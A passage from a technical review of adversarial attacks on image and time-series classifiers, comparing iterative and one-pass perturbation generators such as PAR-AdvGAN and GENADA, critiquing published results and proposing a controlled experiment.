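The function $a$ is $\tanh$ during training and the sign function during the attack. Training needs $\tanh$ because the sign function is flat almost everywhere and would pass no gradient back to the generator. In the attack, the sign function makes every pass use its full share of the budget, $\epsilon/T$. No pass can change a value by more than this, so the total change stays within $\epsilon$ even without clipping. The method therefore needs no penalty on perturbation size, and it also has no discriminator.

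Giving each pass an equal share of the budget limits how much later passes can correct earlier ones. With five passes, each value in the series ends $\epsilon$, $0.6\epsilon$ or $0.2\epsilon$ above or below where it started. It reaches the edge of the budget only if all five passes move it in the same direction, and a single pass in the wrong direction leaves it at $0.6\epsilon$. I-FGSM with $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ has the same limitation.

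Unlike PAR-AdvGAN, iterative GENADA receives only the current series, not the original or the pass number. Zhang and colleagues supplied the original mainly to prevent runaway growth of the perturbation, which iterative GENADA prevents by dividing the budget across passes. But its generator still cannot distinguish an unusual value in the measurement from one introduced by an earlier pass.

During training, the gradient flows back through the classifier and then through the generator's passes. Storing every pass takes memory proportional to $T$, so Baronov and colleagues let the gradient flow through only the last $k$ passes, with $k = 3$. They also start training with three passes and add one per epoch (one run through the training data) until they reach the chosen $T$, mostly 5 or 15.

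At $T = 15$, the first twelve passes supply the starting point for the last three, but training does not directly correct them for their effect on the outcome. They still change because all the passes share the same weights. Gradually increasing the number of passes also helps, since every pass was among the last three at some epoch. Within those three, a pass can learn to prepare for the next one, which it does not learn from PAR-AdvGAN's pass-by-pass updates.

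Baronov and colleagues present the attack as black-box, which is accurate only if the classifier that supplies the training gradients is a surrogate.

### Distilling several gradient steps into one pass

GENADA's distilled variant reverses the approach and does the refinement before the generator starts to learn. The attacker first runs I-FGSM, the "teacher", on every training series and stores the resulting perturbations $\delta^{\mathrm{T}}$. The generator, or "student", then learns to reproduce them by minimising

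$$\mathbb{E}_x \big\| \delta^{\mathrm{S}}(x) - \delta^{\mathrm{T}}(x) \big\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_x \big\| \delta^{\mathrm{S}}(x) \big\|_2^2, \qquad \delta^{\mathrm{S}}(x) = \epsilon^{\mathrm{S}} \tanh\big(G(x)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ weights an optional penalty on size. The student can also work in several passes, but Baronov and colleagues normally use one. After the teacher finishes, training needs no further gradients from the classifier. For the 613 training series in one of their data sets, a ten-step teacher computes 6,130 gradients. Ordinary one-pass GENADA computes one per series per epoch, or 122,600 over the maximum of 200 epochs.

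The student keeps $\tanh$ during the attack because I-FGSM often leaves values between the two limits of the budget, which the sign function could not reproduce. The student's attack budget always equals the teacher's, but its training budget can differ, and this affects how strong the copy is. If the teacher moved a value by its full budget of 0.4, a student that trains with a budget of 0.8 can match this with $\tanh(G(x)) = 0.5$, but it then moves the value by only 0.2 in the attack, where its budget is 0.4. A student that trains with a budget of 0.2 pushes $\tanh$ as close to 1 as it can, and moves the value by nearly 0.4 in the attack. But it does the same where the teacher moved a value by only 0.2, so the smaller training budget makes the attack stronger but loses the intermediate values that $\tanh$ was meant to preserve.

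Training a generator to match the teacher's perturbation can also raise the classifier's loss less than training it on that loss directly. The previous section compared two images that have the same gradient at the start but reach their highest losses at $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. If the teacher finds both maxima and the student cannot distinguish the images, the student minimizes its squared error by outputting the average of the two maxima, $(1,0)$, where each image has a loss of 1. A generator trained on the classifier's loss would instead output $(1,1)$ for both, with losses of −0.8 and 3.2. The average loss of 1.2 is higher, but the attack on the first image makes the classifier more confident of the right answer.

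In experiments by Baronov and colleagues, one type of student surpassed its teacher against two classifiers, although they describe the teacher's success rate as a hard upper limit for the student. That limit applies to a perfect copy, but an imperfect one may do better by accident or because it smooths out the teacher's mistakes.

### Learned attackers that receive gradients

In an earlier line of work, researchers trained networks to carry out the gradient attack itself. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, wanted a cheaper and stronger inner attack for adversarial training, so they trained an attacking network and a classifier together. Their "naive" attacker receives only the image, like AdvGAN. Another version also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image. The two-step version applies the same network twice:

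$$\delta_1 = g\big(x, \nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big), \qquad \delta_2 = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_1 + g\big(x_1, \nabla_x L(f(x_1), y)\big)\Big), \qquad x_1 = x + \delta_1 .$$

As in PAR-AdvGAN, one network produces both increments, but here the attacker computes a new gradient at $x_1$ before the second pass, so the second increment can take into account the first one's effect on the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained against the naive attacker kept 0.01% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.2% for one trained against the gradient-fed attacker and 54.3% for one trained against the two-step version. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a generator given only the image lacks essential information about the classifier. Joint training exaggerates this disadvantage because the classifier changes with every update, so a generator without gradients always relies on what it learned about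 earlier versions. An attacker who faces a fixed classifier can train the generator until it has caught up.

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, removed the image from the input altogether. Their recurrent network, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, handles each pixel separately. It receives the pixel's current gradient $g_t$, updates a memory $h_t$ of ten numbers and outputs a move:

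$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(U g_t + W h_t), \qquad \delta_t = \tanh(V h_t).$$

The attacker adds the moves to the image, projects the result into the budget and computes the next gradient. It uses the same 120 weights for every pixel, with 10 each in $U$ and $V$ and 100 in $W$. L2LDA, an earlier iterative attacker built on a convolutional generator, has 500,944 weights. The formulas omit constant terms because they would keep moving a pixel after its gradient had shrunk near a maximum.

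This network learns a rule for using gradients, such as how far to move when the sign keeps changing, rather than what an effective perturbation looks like. Xiong and Hsieh trained it on the sum of the losses after steps 1 to 10, with step $t$ weighted by $t$, so that early progress counted but the final result counted most. Its advantage over PGD was largest in the first few steps. The rule also kept working beyond its training length, with accuracy falling a little further when they ran it for 40 steps.

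### Refinement with and without feedback

The $T$ passes of iterative GENADA or PAR-AdvGAN, like the two passes in the previous section, amount to one deeper network. They provide no new information about the target, whereas PGD obtains a new gradient at every step.

If a defender retrains the classifier after the attacker has trained a generator, the generator still produces the same perturbation as before at every pass. An attacker who has access to the new weights and runs PGD, or the recurrent rule of Xiong and Hsieh, follows the new gradients from the first step.

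| Attack | Input to the network on each pass | Gradients per image during the attack | Passes in training | Passes in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-AdvGAN | current image and original | none | 10 | 1 to 3 |
| Dual-Flow | current image, stage and, on the way back, target class | none | 6 out, 6 back | 6 out, 6 back |
| Iterative GENADA | current series | none | 3, rising mostly to 5 or 15 | mostly 5 or 15 |
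| Distilled GENADA | original series | none | usually 1 | usually 1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, two-step | current image and its gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Xiong and Hsieh | each pixel's gradient and memory | 1 per step | 10 | 10 or 40 |
| PGD | no network | 1 per step | none | any number |

Any benefit from a generator's extra passes must therefore come from its architecture and training, so the proper comparison for a ten-pass generator is a one-pass generator ten times as deep, trained on the same loss. If depth were all that mattered, both would outperform a one-pass generator of ordinary depth.

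In a transfer attack, PGD gets its feedback from the surrogate, not the target. Zhang and colleagues overlook this when they explain why PAR-AdvGAN did worse than TI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM that smooths each gradient, on two of their adversarially trained targets. They attribute the result mainly to TI-FGSM's continued interaction with "the model" while it generates the perturbation. That model was the surrogate, so neither attack received any information from the target. TI-FGSM's advantage must have come from how it used the surrogate's gradients, including how it smoothed them.

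An attacker who can query the target can submit the image after each pass and stop as soon as the target makes an error, which avoids unnecessary changes. The target's outputs don't affect the next increment, though, unless the generator was built to take them as input.

### The many steps of diffusion-based attacks

Diffusion-based attacks can involve hundreds of network passes, most of which serve to produce a natural-looking image. In one common approach, the attacker treats the entire sampling process as a function of its starting latent, the compressed representation the model works in, and changes that latent to fool a classifier. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) gives an example with 30 sampling steps and 30 rounds of optimisation, or about 900 runs of the denoising network per image. Only the optimisation rounds correspond to steps of PGD, because each one uses a new gradient from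 the classifier.

The attacker can also intervene inside the sampling process. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) optimises the starting latent and, in the last few denoising steps, estimates the finished image and uses a surrogate's gradient to steer the next step. It first blends the estimate with the original image, because the surrogate was trained on clean images and may be unreliable on half-denoised ones. *TRAIL* (2025) also adds classifier gradients at each denoising step, after adapting the diffusion model's weights to the image under attack. Both methods use feedback, but in a transfer attack it again comes from the surrogate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues also cap how much the latent changes instead of how much each pixel changes, so their success rates are not directly comparable with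 those of attacks under a per-pixel budget.

A diffusion model needs no gradients during the attack if it has already been trained to produce adversarial images. Dual-Flow does this by fine-tuning against a surrogate. The overview in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another method, in which researchers poisoned a diffusion model's training set so that the model would generate adversarial images without guidance.

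## Do refining generators outperform one-pass generators?

PAR-AdvGAN, which adds to its own perturbation over several passes, fooled more models than the one-pass AdvGAN in most of its developers' tests. But it was often well ahead after a single pass, before any refinement. On time series, an iterative version of GENADA did better than the one-pass version in fewer than half the cases. Neither group's main results separate the effect of extra passes from the other differences between the generators.

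### PAR-AdvGAN and AdvGAN on the same surrogate

Zhang and colleagues presented PAR-AdvGAN in 2025 at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, and have released their code. They tested PAR-AdvGAN on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, using only transfer attacks. The five surrogates were four convolutional networks (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-50) and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. Three of the targets were defended, all by ensemble adversarial training, a method from 2017. Two of these, ens3 and ens4, are versions of Inception-v3, and the third is a version of Inception-ResNet-v2.

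Each attack has three results per surrogate, at a small, a medium and a large perturbation size. According to the paper's appendix, the three sizes for PAR-AdvGAN correspond to one, two and three passes. For AdvGAN they correspond to three different clipping limits. These are the results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, averaged over four undefended and three defended targets:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
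|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN: clipping limit | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| AdvGAN: average change | 8.41 | 9.88 | 10.26 |
| AdvGAN: mean success rate | 31.0% | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| PAR-AdvGAN: passes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PAR-AdvGAN: clipping limit | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| PAR-AdvGAN: average change | 8.29 | 9.27 | 9.95 |
| PAR-AdvGAN: mean success rate | 55.6% | 66.5% | 72.8% |

PAR-AdvGAN leads by 24.5 percentage points with one pass, 8.6 with two and 9.0 with three. Refinement during the attack cannot explain the largest lead, because a single pass includes no refinement.

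The two generators also differ in design. PAR-AdvGAN's generator takes the original image as a second input, trains on images it has already perturbed, and uses different losses. The appendix lists a penalty weight of 1 for PAR-AdvGAN and 0.1 for AdvGAN. The second input can't help directly on the first pass, when both inputs are the same image, but it may have helped during training.

The clipping limits may matter as much as any of these. At the small setting, AdvGAN could change a pixel value by at most 10 and changed it by 8.41 on average, so most changes must have been close to the limit. PAR-AdvGAN made a slightly smaller average change but could change any one value by up to 16, so it could make larger changes where they did the most damage.

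Zhang and colleagues matched the attacks on average change, and by that measure PAR-AdvGAN's redesign accounts for most of its lead. When the attacks are compared by clipping limit, the usual perturbation budget, PAR-AdvGAN has no lead until the second pass. One pass with a limit of 16 succeeded less often than AdvGAN with a limit of 14 (55.6% against 58.0%). With two passes, PAR-AdvGAN overtook AdvGAN even when AdvGAN's limit was 18.

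The pattern also varies with the surrogate. With Inception-ResNet-v2, PAR-AdvGAN led by 19.4 points at the small setting and 16.1 at the medium one, but AdvGAN led by 16.5 at the large one. With Inception-v4 and ResNet-50, PAR-AdvGAN's lead was widest at the large setting, mainly because AdvGAN had become worse. AdvGAN's mean success fell from 57.4% to 49.4% with Inception-v4, although its average change had grown, and from 27.7% to 17.3% with ResNet-50, which is below FGSM's 21.1%. These drops suggest that AdvGAN's training sometimes goes badly. Each setting has only one figure, so we can't tell how much of any lead is due to chance.

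The averages in the table exclude a test against the undefended Inception-ResNet-v2. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, PAR-AdvGAN scored higher than AdvGAN with one pass (27.1% versus 13.9%), but lower with two (35.2% versus 38.9%) and three (41.4% versus 43.2%).

### What the later passes add

Comparing PAR-AdvGAN's one-pass and three-pass versions avoids most of these problems. With Inception-v3 as the source model, the three-pass version's mean success rate was 17.3 percentage points higher under the same clipping limit of 16. But its average perturbation was also 20% larger, at 9.95 rather than 8.29, and larger perturbations usually fool more models even without refinement.

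The gradient attacks in the same experiment give some idea of how much a larger perturbation helps on its own. I-FGSM gained 3.9 points when its average change grew from 8.46 to 9.96, and none of the seven gradient attacks gained more than 5.5 points between its small and large settings. This suggests that PAR-AdvGAN's later passes do more than enlarge the perturbation. But AdvGAN gained 32.8 points between its small and large settings with no additional passes. Some of that gain must come from size and some from differences between separately trained generators, and we can't separate the two using these figures.

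One control would be to multiply the one-pass perturbation by 1.2, clip it to 16 and submit the result. If success rose from 55.6% to about 73%, the second and third passes would have only made the perturbation larger. If it rose by only a few points, those passes would have usefully changed the perturbation's pattern.

In their ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time, Zhang and colleagues vary the penalty weight instead. Perturbations transferred best with a weight of 0.8 at a clipping limit of 20, and with a weight of 1 at a limit of 16. For a weight of 1 and a limit of 16, they list average changes of 8.95, 10.88 and 11.40, which are larger than the 8.29, 9.27 and 9.95 in the main experiment, although the settings appear to be the same. If they were the same, retraining the generator changed the size of its perturbations about as much as adding a pass did.

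### Results on the defended models

The next table gives success rates, in per cent, at the small, medium and large settings. TI-FGSM, which smooths each gradient, was the strongest gradient attack on these targets with the four convolutional surrogates. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, DI-FGSM, an iterative attack that randomly resizes the image before computing each gradient, did better than TI-FGSM but worse than PAR-AdvGAN.

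| Surrogate | Attack | Inception-ResNet-v2 ens | Inception-v3 ens4 | Inception-v3 ens3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | PAR-AdvGAN | 28.0 / 39.0 / 46.5 | 45.7 / 60.8 / 69.4 | 39.4 / 53.5 / 63.8 |
| | AdvGAN | 9.9 / 25.7 / 26.5 | 30.2 / 54.5 / 63.0 | 15.1 / 44.0 / 52.5 |
| | TI-FGSM | 21.4 / 25.9 / 25.8 | 34.1 / 37.7 / 39.2 | 31.6 / 34.8 / 35.3 |
| Inception-v4 | PAR-AdvGAN | 15.7 / 25.6 / 30.2 | 35.0 / 50.9 / 58.2 | 13.0 / 17.4 / 20.2 |
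| | AdvGAN | 16.0 / 25.7 / 21.1 | 20.3 / 54.6 / 43.0 | 13.4 / 26.5 / 24.4 |
| | TI-FGSM | 24.1 / 28.5 / 32.0 | 34.8 / 39.3 / 40.3 | 33.6 / 38.5 / 39.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | PAR-AdvGAN | 16.5 / 18.7 / 19.2 | 25.3 / 27.8 / 29.9 | 31.1 / 33.7 / 35.8 |
| | AdvGAN | 5.6 / 7.4 / 40.3 | 14.0 / 15.4 / 45.2 | 12.0 / 17.4 / 52.5 |
| | TI-FGSM | 39.5 / 41.1 / 40.9 | 44.0 / 44.8 / 48.8 | 43.3 / 45.2 / 46.5 |
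| ResNet-50 | PAR-AdvGAN | 25.4 / 32.0 / 42.9 | 42.3 / 51.6 / 60.1 | 36.3 / 46.6 / 57.3 |
| | TI-FGSM | 24.7 / 28.1 / 31.3 | 35.4 / 39.1 / 41.2 | 34.4 / 36.5 / 38.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | PAR-AdvGAN | 55.2 / 62.5 / 66.3 | 73.9 / 79.5 / 83.1 | 82.3 / 87.6 / 90.6 |
| | AdvGAN | – / 50.0 / 60.5 | – / 69.5 / 79.1 | – / 74.9 / 83.4 |
| | TI-FGSM | 52.1 / 53.0 / 57.7 | 59.4 / 62.4 / 63.6 | 56.4 / 58.6 / 61.2 |

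With Inception-v3 as the source model, PAR-AdvGAN had the highest success rate in all nine comparisons. Its average lead over AdvGAN on the defended models was again largest with one pass (19.3 points, compared with 9.7 with two passes and 12.6 with three).

Inception-v4 gave much poorer results. AdvGAN and TI-FGSM each beat PAR-AdvGAN in six of the nine comparisons, including all three on ens3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the losses to TI-FGSM but call the difference slight. That is fair for the defended Inception-ResNet-v2, where the gap was 2 to 8 points, but on ens3 it was about 20 points at every setting. One pass of PAR-AdvGAN fooled ens3 on 13.0% of images, no better than FGSM's 13.1%.

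With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, TI-FGSM beat PAR-AdvGAN in every comparison, by 11 to 23 points. SINI-FGSM, an iterative attack that adds momentum and averages gradients over scaled copies of the image, also beat PAR-AdvGAN in every comparison, but by smaller margins. AdvGAN trailed PAR-AdvGAN at the small and medium settings but beat it on all three defended models at the large setting.

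That jump isn't good evidence for AdvGAN, because its clipping limit at the large setting was 28, against 20 for PAR-AdvGAN. AdvGAN's average change is also unknown, because the appendix lists the same three values for it as for FGSM (10.6939, 11.6411 and 12.5852). These values fit FGSM, which had limits of 11, 12 and 13 and moves almost every pixel value by the full amount, so someone probably copied them into AdvGAN's entry by mistake.

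With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PAR-AdvGAN beat TI-FGSM in all nine comparisons, though with one pass its lead on the defended Inception-ResNet-v2 was less than one percentage point. AdvGAN never got above 23.9% on ens3 or 19.9% on ens4 with the same surrogate.

The ViT-B/16 results contain another apparent copying error, which is why the table has dashes. At the small setting, AdvGAN and DI-FGSM have identical entries for all eight targets and for average change and mean success. These numbers rise smoothly into DI-FGSM's later entries but not into AdvGAN's, so they probably belong to DI-FGSM. In the six remaining comparisons on defended models, PAR-AdvGAN led AdvGAN by 4 to 13 points. Zhang and colleagues report an average lead over AdvGAN of 6.85 points across all targets with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. Without the doubtful entries, the lead is 7.0 points, so the apparent error hardly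 affects their conclusion.

Changing the surrogate had a larger effect than adding passes. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, one pass fooled ens3 on 82.3% of images, whereas three passes with Inception-v3 fooled it on 63.8%, with nearly the same average change. With ViT-B/16, both one-pass AdvGAN and PAR-AdvGAN fooled ens3 more often than they fooled the undefended Inception-v3. Ensemble adversarial training evidently gave no protection against perturbations made with a transformer surrogate, refined or not.

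### Improving AdvGAN without extra passes

Five of the seven people who developed PAR-AdvGAN had earlier worked on *GE-AdvGAN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a different improvement to AdvGAN. It keeps the generator at one pass and changes the gradient that trains it. The method is based on the observation that models differ in their sensitivity to different spatial frequencies (coarse and fine patterns in an image). A gradient from one surrogate may therefore lead the generator to perturbations that work on that surrogate but few other models.

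For each training image, GE-AdvGAN makes ten altered copies of the current perturbed image $x + G(x)$. It adds noise, uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite the image as a sum of wave patterns, multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random number centred on 1, and converts the result back to pixels. If $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the copies, the attacker computes

$$s = \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_i} L(f(x_i), y)\right)$$

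and adjusts the generator's weights so that its output moves in the direction $s$. Gradient components that appear in only a few copies tend to cancel out. Training thus needs ten gradients where AdvGAN needs one, but the finished generator still runs only once per image.

GE-AdvGAN had a higher success rate than AdvGAN in all twelve combinations of four surrogates and three defended targets, by 20 to 62 points, and it changed images less on average. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a clipping limit of 16, GE-AdvGAN's success rates were 82.4% on ens3, 79.7% on ens4 and 69.9% on the defended Inception-ResNet-v2, compared with 48.8%, 48.8% and 26.9% for AdvGAN.

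These figures show that a one-pass generator can improve on AdvGAN by more than PAR-AdvGAN did in its developers' own tests from Inception-v3. They don't show that GE-AdvGAN is stronger than PAR-AdvGAN, because its average change from Inception-v3 was 13.9, compared with 9.95 for PAR-AdvGAN after three passes, and Zhang and colleagues did not include it among their baselines. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping group, later extended gradient editing into a broader framework.

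The same experiments raise doubts about AdvGAN as a baseline. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it fooled Inception-v3 on only 54.7% of images when trained on that model, and Inception-ResNet-v2 on only 33.4% when trained on that one. GE-AdvGAN reached 95.9% and 90.6%, also in one pass, so AdvGAN's low rates cannot reflect a general limit of one-pass generators. An attack that fails so often on the model it was trained on is unlikely to transfer well to others. Zhang and colleagues' AdvGAN did about as well as Zhu and colleagues' on two of the three defended models and better on ens4, with a smaller average change (10.26 versus 15.2). AdvGAN's results evidently depend a good deal on who trains it and how.

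Zhu and colleagues define an "absolute perturbation ratio" as the average absolute change per pixel value. The similar "perturbation rate" in the PAR-AdvGAN paper is very likely the same quantity.

### Speed

Zhang and colleagues can claim more confidently that a trained generator is fast. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, PAR-AdvGAN processed 335.5 images a second, compared with 176.5 for FGSM, 10.6 for I-FGSM and 5.5 for PGD. Its speed advantage grows with the size of the surrogate. With Inception-ResNet-v2, FGSM slowed to 76.1 images a second because each gradient took longer to compute, while PAR-AdvGAN stayed at 332.8 because it doesn't run the surrogate during the attack.

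Zhang and colleagues left AdvGAN out of their speed comparison, although its speed would show how much time refinement adds. Three passes should take about three times as long as one through the same network, but they don't specify how many passes the 335.5 figure involved, so the added time can't be inferred from that figure either. Zhu and colleagues measured 2,217.7 images a second for GE-AdvGAN on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, but they also left out AdvGAN. The two speeds come from separate experiments, so the ratio between them is weak evidence of the number of passes.

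The iterative baselines also seem to have used different numbers of steps. MI-FGSM differs from I-FGSM only in keeping a running average of past gradients, which adds almost no computation, yet it processed 42.7 images a second, four times as many as I-FGSM. It must have taken about a quarter as many steps. Any speed advantage over iterative attacks therefore depends heavily on how many steps those attacks use.

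These speeds exclude training time. At 5.5 images a second, PGD perturbs all 1,000 test images in about three minutes. A generator saves time only if training it takes less than that or if the attacker has many more images to perturb. Once trained, though, PAR-AdvGAN could make at least thirty passes over an image in the time I-FGSM takes to attack it, so speed does not justify limiting the generator to three passes.

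### One-pass and iterative GENADA

GENADA allows a closer comparison of one-pass and iterative generators, because its two versions train on the same classification loss and limit the perturbation by the same rule. Baronov and colleagues tested both on three small data sets of time series, each with two classes: PowerCons (180 series for training and 180 for testing), GunPoint (50 and 150) and Strawberry (613 and 370). On each data set they attacked three kinds of classifier: LSTM, a recurrent network; ResCNN, a convolutional network; and PatchTST, a transformer. None of the nine classifiers was defended. The perturbation budget was between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data.

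The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of test series whose predicted class changed:

| Data set and classifier | FGSM | I-FGSM | One-pass GENADA | Iterative GENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
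| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |

I-FGSM beat FGSM in eight of the nine cases, often by a wide margin, but the iterative generator beat the one-pass generator in only four. The iterative generator's average fooling rate was slightly higher, 73.7% against 70.8%, but only because of the LSTM trained on PowerCons. Across the other eight classifiers, the one-pass generator averaged 77.4% and the iterative generator 74.5%.

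This difference is expected if refinement works mainly through feedback, which I-FGSM gets at each of its ten steps and iterative GENADA never gets. The exception among the gradient attacks was the PowerCons LSTM, where I-FGSM did worse than FGSM (11.3% against 36.1%). The iterative generator reached 67.4% there, so effective perturbations did exist within the budget. The local gradient must have pointed in a poor direction on that classifier, and a generator trained on many series found a better one.

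The comparison has a serious weakness because it doesn't hold the generator's architecture fixed. Baronov and colleagues tried five network architectures as generators and report each type of attack's best fooling rate across the five. The best one-pass and iterative generators for a given classifier may therefore have different architectures, and the gap between them may be due more to architecture than to the number of passes. Reporting the best of several results also makes every generator look stronger than a typical one. GunPoint's test set is so small that the iterative generator's 6-point lead on the LSTM amounts to nine series.

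The one-pass generator won all three comparisons on Strawberry, the largest data set, and lost four of the six on the smaller ones. Perhaps repeated passes help when training data are scarce, because they give the generator more varied inputs to learn from, but nine cases are too few to establish this. Results for GENADA's distilled variant, a one-pass network trained to copy ten steps of I-FGSM, fit the idea that data matter more than the number of passes. Baronov and colleagues report that the best copies nearly matched I-FGSM's fooling rate on Strawberry, but that several fell well below it on GunPoint, which they attribute to GunPoint's small training set.

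They also offer a theorem about how close a one-pass generator can come to the best perturbation. Let $\delta_x^\star$ be the best perturbation for input $x$, and suppose that some choice of weights brings the generator's output within a distance $\eta$ of it for every input. The theorem bounds the average shortfall in the classifier's loss by

$$\frac{K}{2}\eta^2 + \frac{\gamma^2}{2\mu},$$

where $K$ measures how fast the loss gradient can change, $\gamma$ is the size of the training gradient that remains when training stops, and $\mu$ is a constant that describes how steep the training objective is away from its optimum. The number of passes does not appear. A generator that approximates well and trains well needs only one.

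The proof contains an error in the first term. It treats the loss as flat around $\delta_x^\star$, but the best perturbation usually lies at the edge of the budget, where the loss is still rising. In the two-pixel example, with loss $a + 0.2b - 2ab$, the best corner is $(1,-1)$ and $K = 2$. An output of $(0.9,-1)$ is 0.1 away, so the first term allows a shortfall of 0.01, but the loss actually falls by 0.3, from 2.8 to 2.5. A correct bound needs an extra term proportional to $\eta$. That term also vanishes as the approximation improves, so the conclusion still holds in principle. However, small errors in direction, which extra passes are meant to correct, lower the loss a one-pass generator achieves by much more than the theorem implies.

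Baronov and colleagues write that their transfer experiments support using GENADA in black-box settings, because generators remained effective when their architecture differed from the classifier's. But testing whether it would work for a black-box attacker requires training the generator against one classifier and then using it to attack another.

### An experiment that would isolate refinement

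Measuring the effect of refinement alone requires varying the number of passes while keeping the architecture, losses, training data and final perturbation size the same. The PAR-AdvGAN results come fairly close, since the clipping limit stayed at 16 as the passes increased from one to three, but the average perturbation also grew. GENADA's budget rule fixes the perturbation size, but the architecture varies in the published comparison. An appendix figure in the PAR-AdvGAN paper compares 5, 10 and 15 iterations, but those numbers fit the length of the training loop better than the attack's one to three passes. If so, the figure compares generators that were trained differently.

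Size is the easiest of these to equalise. After the last pass $T$, the attacker can keep only the direction of each pixel's total change and set its amount to the full budget:

$$x^{adv} = x_0 + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(x_T - x_0).$$

Every attack then has the same maximum change. The average change is also the same, except for the effect of pixels that reach black or white or did not move. If three passes still fool more models than one, the later passes must have improved the directions in which pixels move. This rule removes any benefit from moving some pixels less than others, so a second comparison should instead scale the perturbations to a common average size.

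Training needs separate treatment, because a generator may benefit from a multi-pass training loop even if it runs only once in the attack. Four versions would separate the possible causes:

| Generator | Passes in training | Passes in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary depth | 1 | 1 |
| B: ordinary depth | 10 | 1 |
| C: the same trained network as B | 10 | 3 |
| D: three times as deep | 1 | 1 |

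If B has a higher success rate than A, training on perturbed images helps. Refinement during the attack helps only if C outperforms B, and if D does as well as C, the benefit comes from extra computation rather than from the repeated passes themselves. All four should receive the original image as a second input and train on the same number of images, with the same penalty weights.

Because AdvGAN's results varied erratically between settings, the experimenter would have to train each version several times from different random starting weights and report the spread. The defended targets should include models trained on multi-step perturbations, which the PAR-AdvGAN and GENADA experiments did not include. Comparing B with C is the easiest part of the design because it requires no further training. Anyone who runs the released PAR-AdvGAN code could save the images after one and three passes,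 bring both sets to the same size and count the errors.

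## How much do extra steps add against adversarially trained models that the attacker can inspect?

In the PAR-AdvGAN experiments, the attacker never had access to a defended model. When an attacker can compute the defended model's gradients, extra steps may add very little to the attack's success or account for nearly all of it, depending mainly on which attack the defender used in training. Models trained on single-step perturbations can learn to resist FGSM while remaining almost as easy to fool with other attacks.

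### Single-step training on ImageNet

Before 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues applied it to Inception-v3 on ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images they replaced 16 with perturbed versions, computed on the network in its current state, and gave these a weight of 0.3 in the loss, against 1 for clean images. They drew a separate budget for each image, between 0 and 16 intensity levels, because a network trained with one fixed budget resisted only that budget. The perturbation was a single step towards $y_{LL}$, the class that the network considered least likely:

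$$x^{adv} = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y_{LL})\big).$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this attack Step-LL and its repeated version Iter-LL. The table gives the percentage of perturbed images each network classified correctly. On clean images, the ordinary network classified 78.4% correctly and the adversarially trained one 77.6%.

| Attack | Network | $\epsilon=2$ | $\epsilon=4$ | $\epsilon=8$ | $\epsilon=16$ |
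|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | ordinary | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| | trained on Step-LL | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Iter-LL | ordinary | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| | trained on Step-LL | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| I-FGSM | ordinary | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| | trained on Step-LL | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

Adversarial training almost cancelled the effect of a single step, but it hardly helped against the same attack repeated. At a budget of 2, Kurakin and colleagues' rule for the number of steps allows only two or three, but these were enough to cut the trained network's accuracy from 73.5% to 29.1%. I-FGSM did slightly more damage to the trained network than to the ordinary one. At the larger budgets, I-FGSM was much weaker than Iter-LL, so the choice of loss mattered as well as the number of steps.

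Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative perturbations, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suspected that the network was too small. Doubling the number of filters brought accuracy under single-step attacks close to clean accuracy, but none of their networks came close to clean accuracy under iterative attacks.

### Label leaking

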